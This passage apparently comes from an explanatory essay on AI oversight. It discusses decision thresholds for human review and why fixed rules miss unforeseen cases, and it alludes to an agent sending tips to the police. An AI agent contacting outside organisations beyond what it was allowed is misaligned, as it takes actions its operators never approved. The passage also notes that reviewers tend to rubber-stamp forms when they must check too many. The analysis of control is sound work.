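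A fixed cut-off of 0.5 bits is also simple, but it would flag none of the 1,000 children. The 1% threshold works because whoever set it considered the losses. Setting thresholds directly, as Horvitz does, can therefore keep most of the benefit of a measure over decisions without calculating losses for every answer. People choose a threshold for each type of decision in advance, and can publish and debate it.

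Fixed rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. A list of dangerous actions written before July 2026 might well have left out tips to the police. A broader rule requiring a person to approve every form an agent sends to an outside organisation would have covered the case. But if an agent fills in 1,000 forms a day, reviewing them would take almost 17 hours even at one minute each, and reviewers would be strongly tempted to approve forms without reading them. To save reviewers' time for submissions that could harm someone, the organisation running the agent could exempt forms that are easy to withdraw, or let agents practise on copies of websites.
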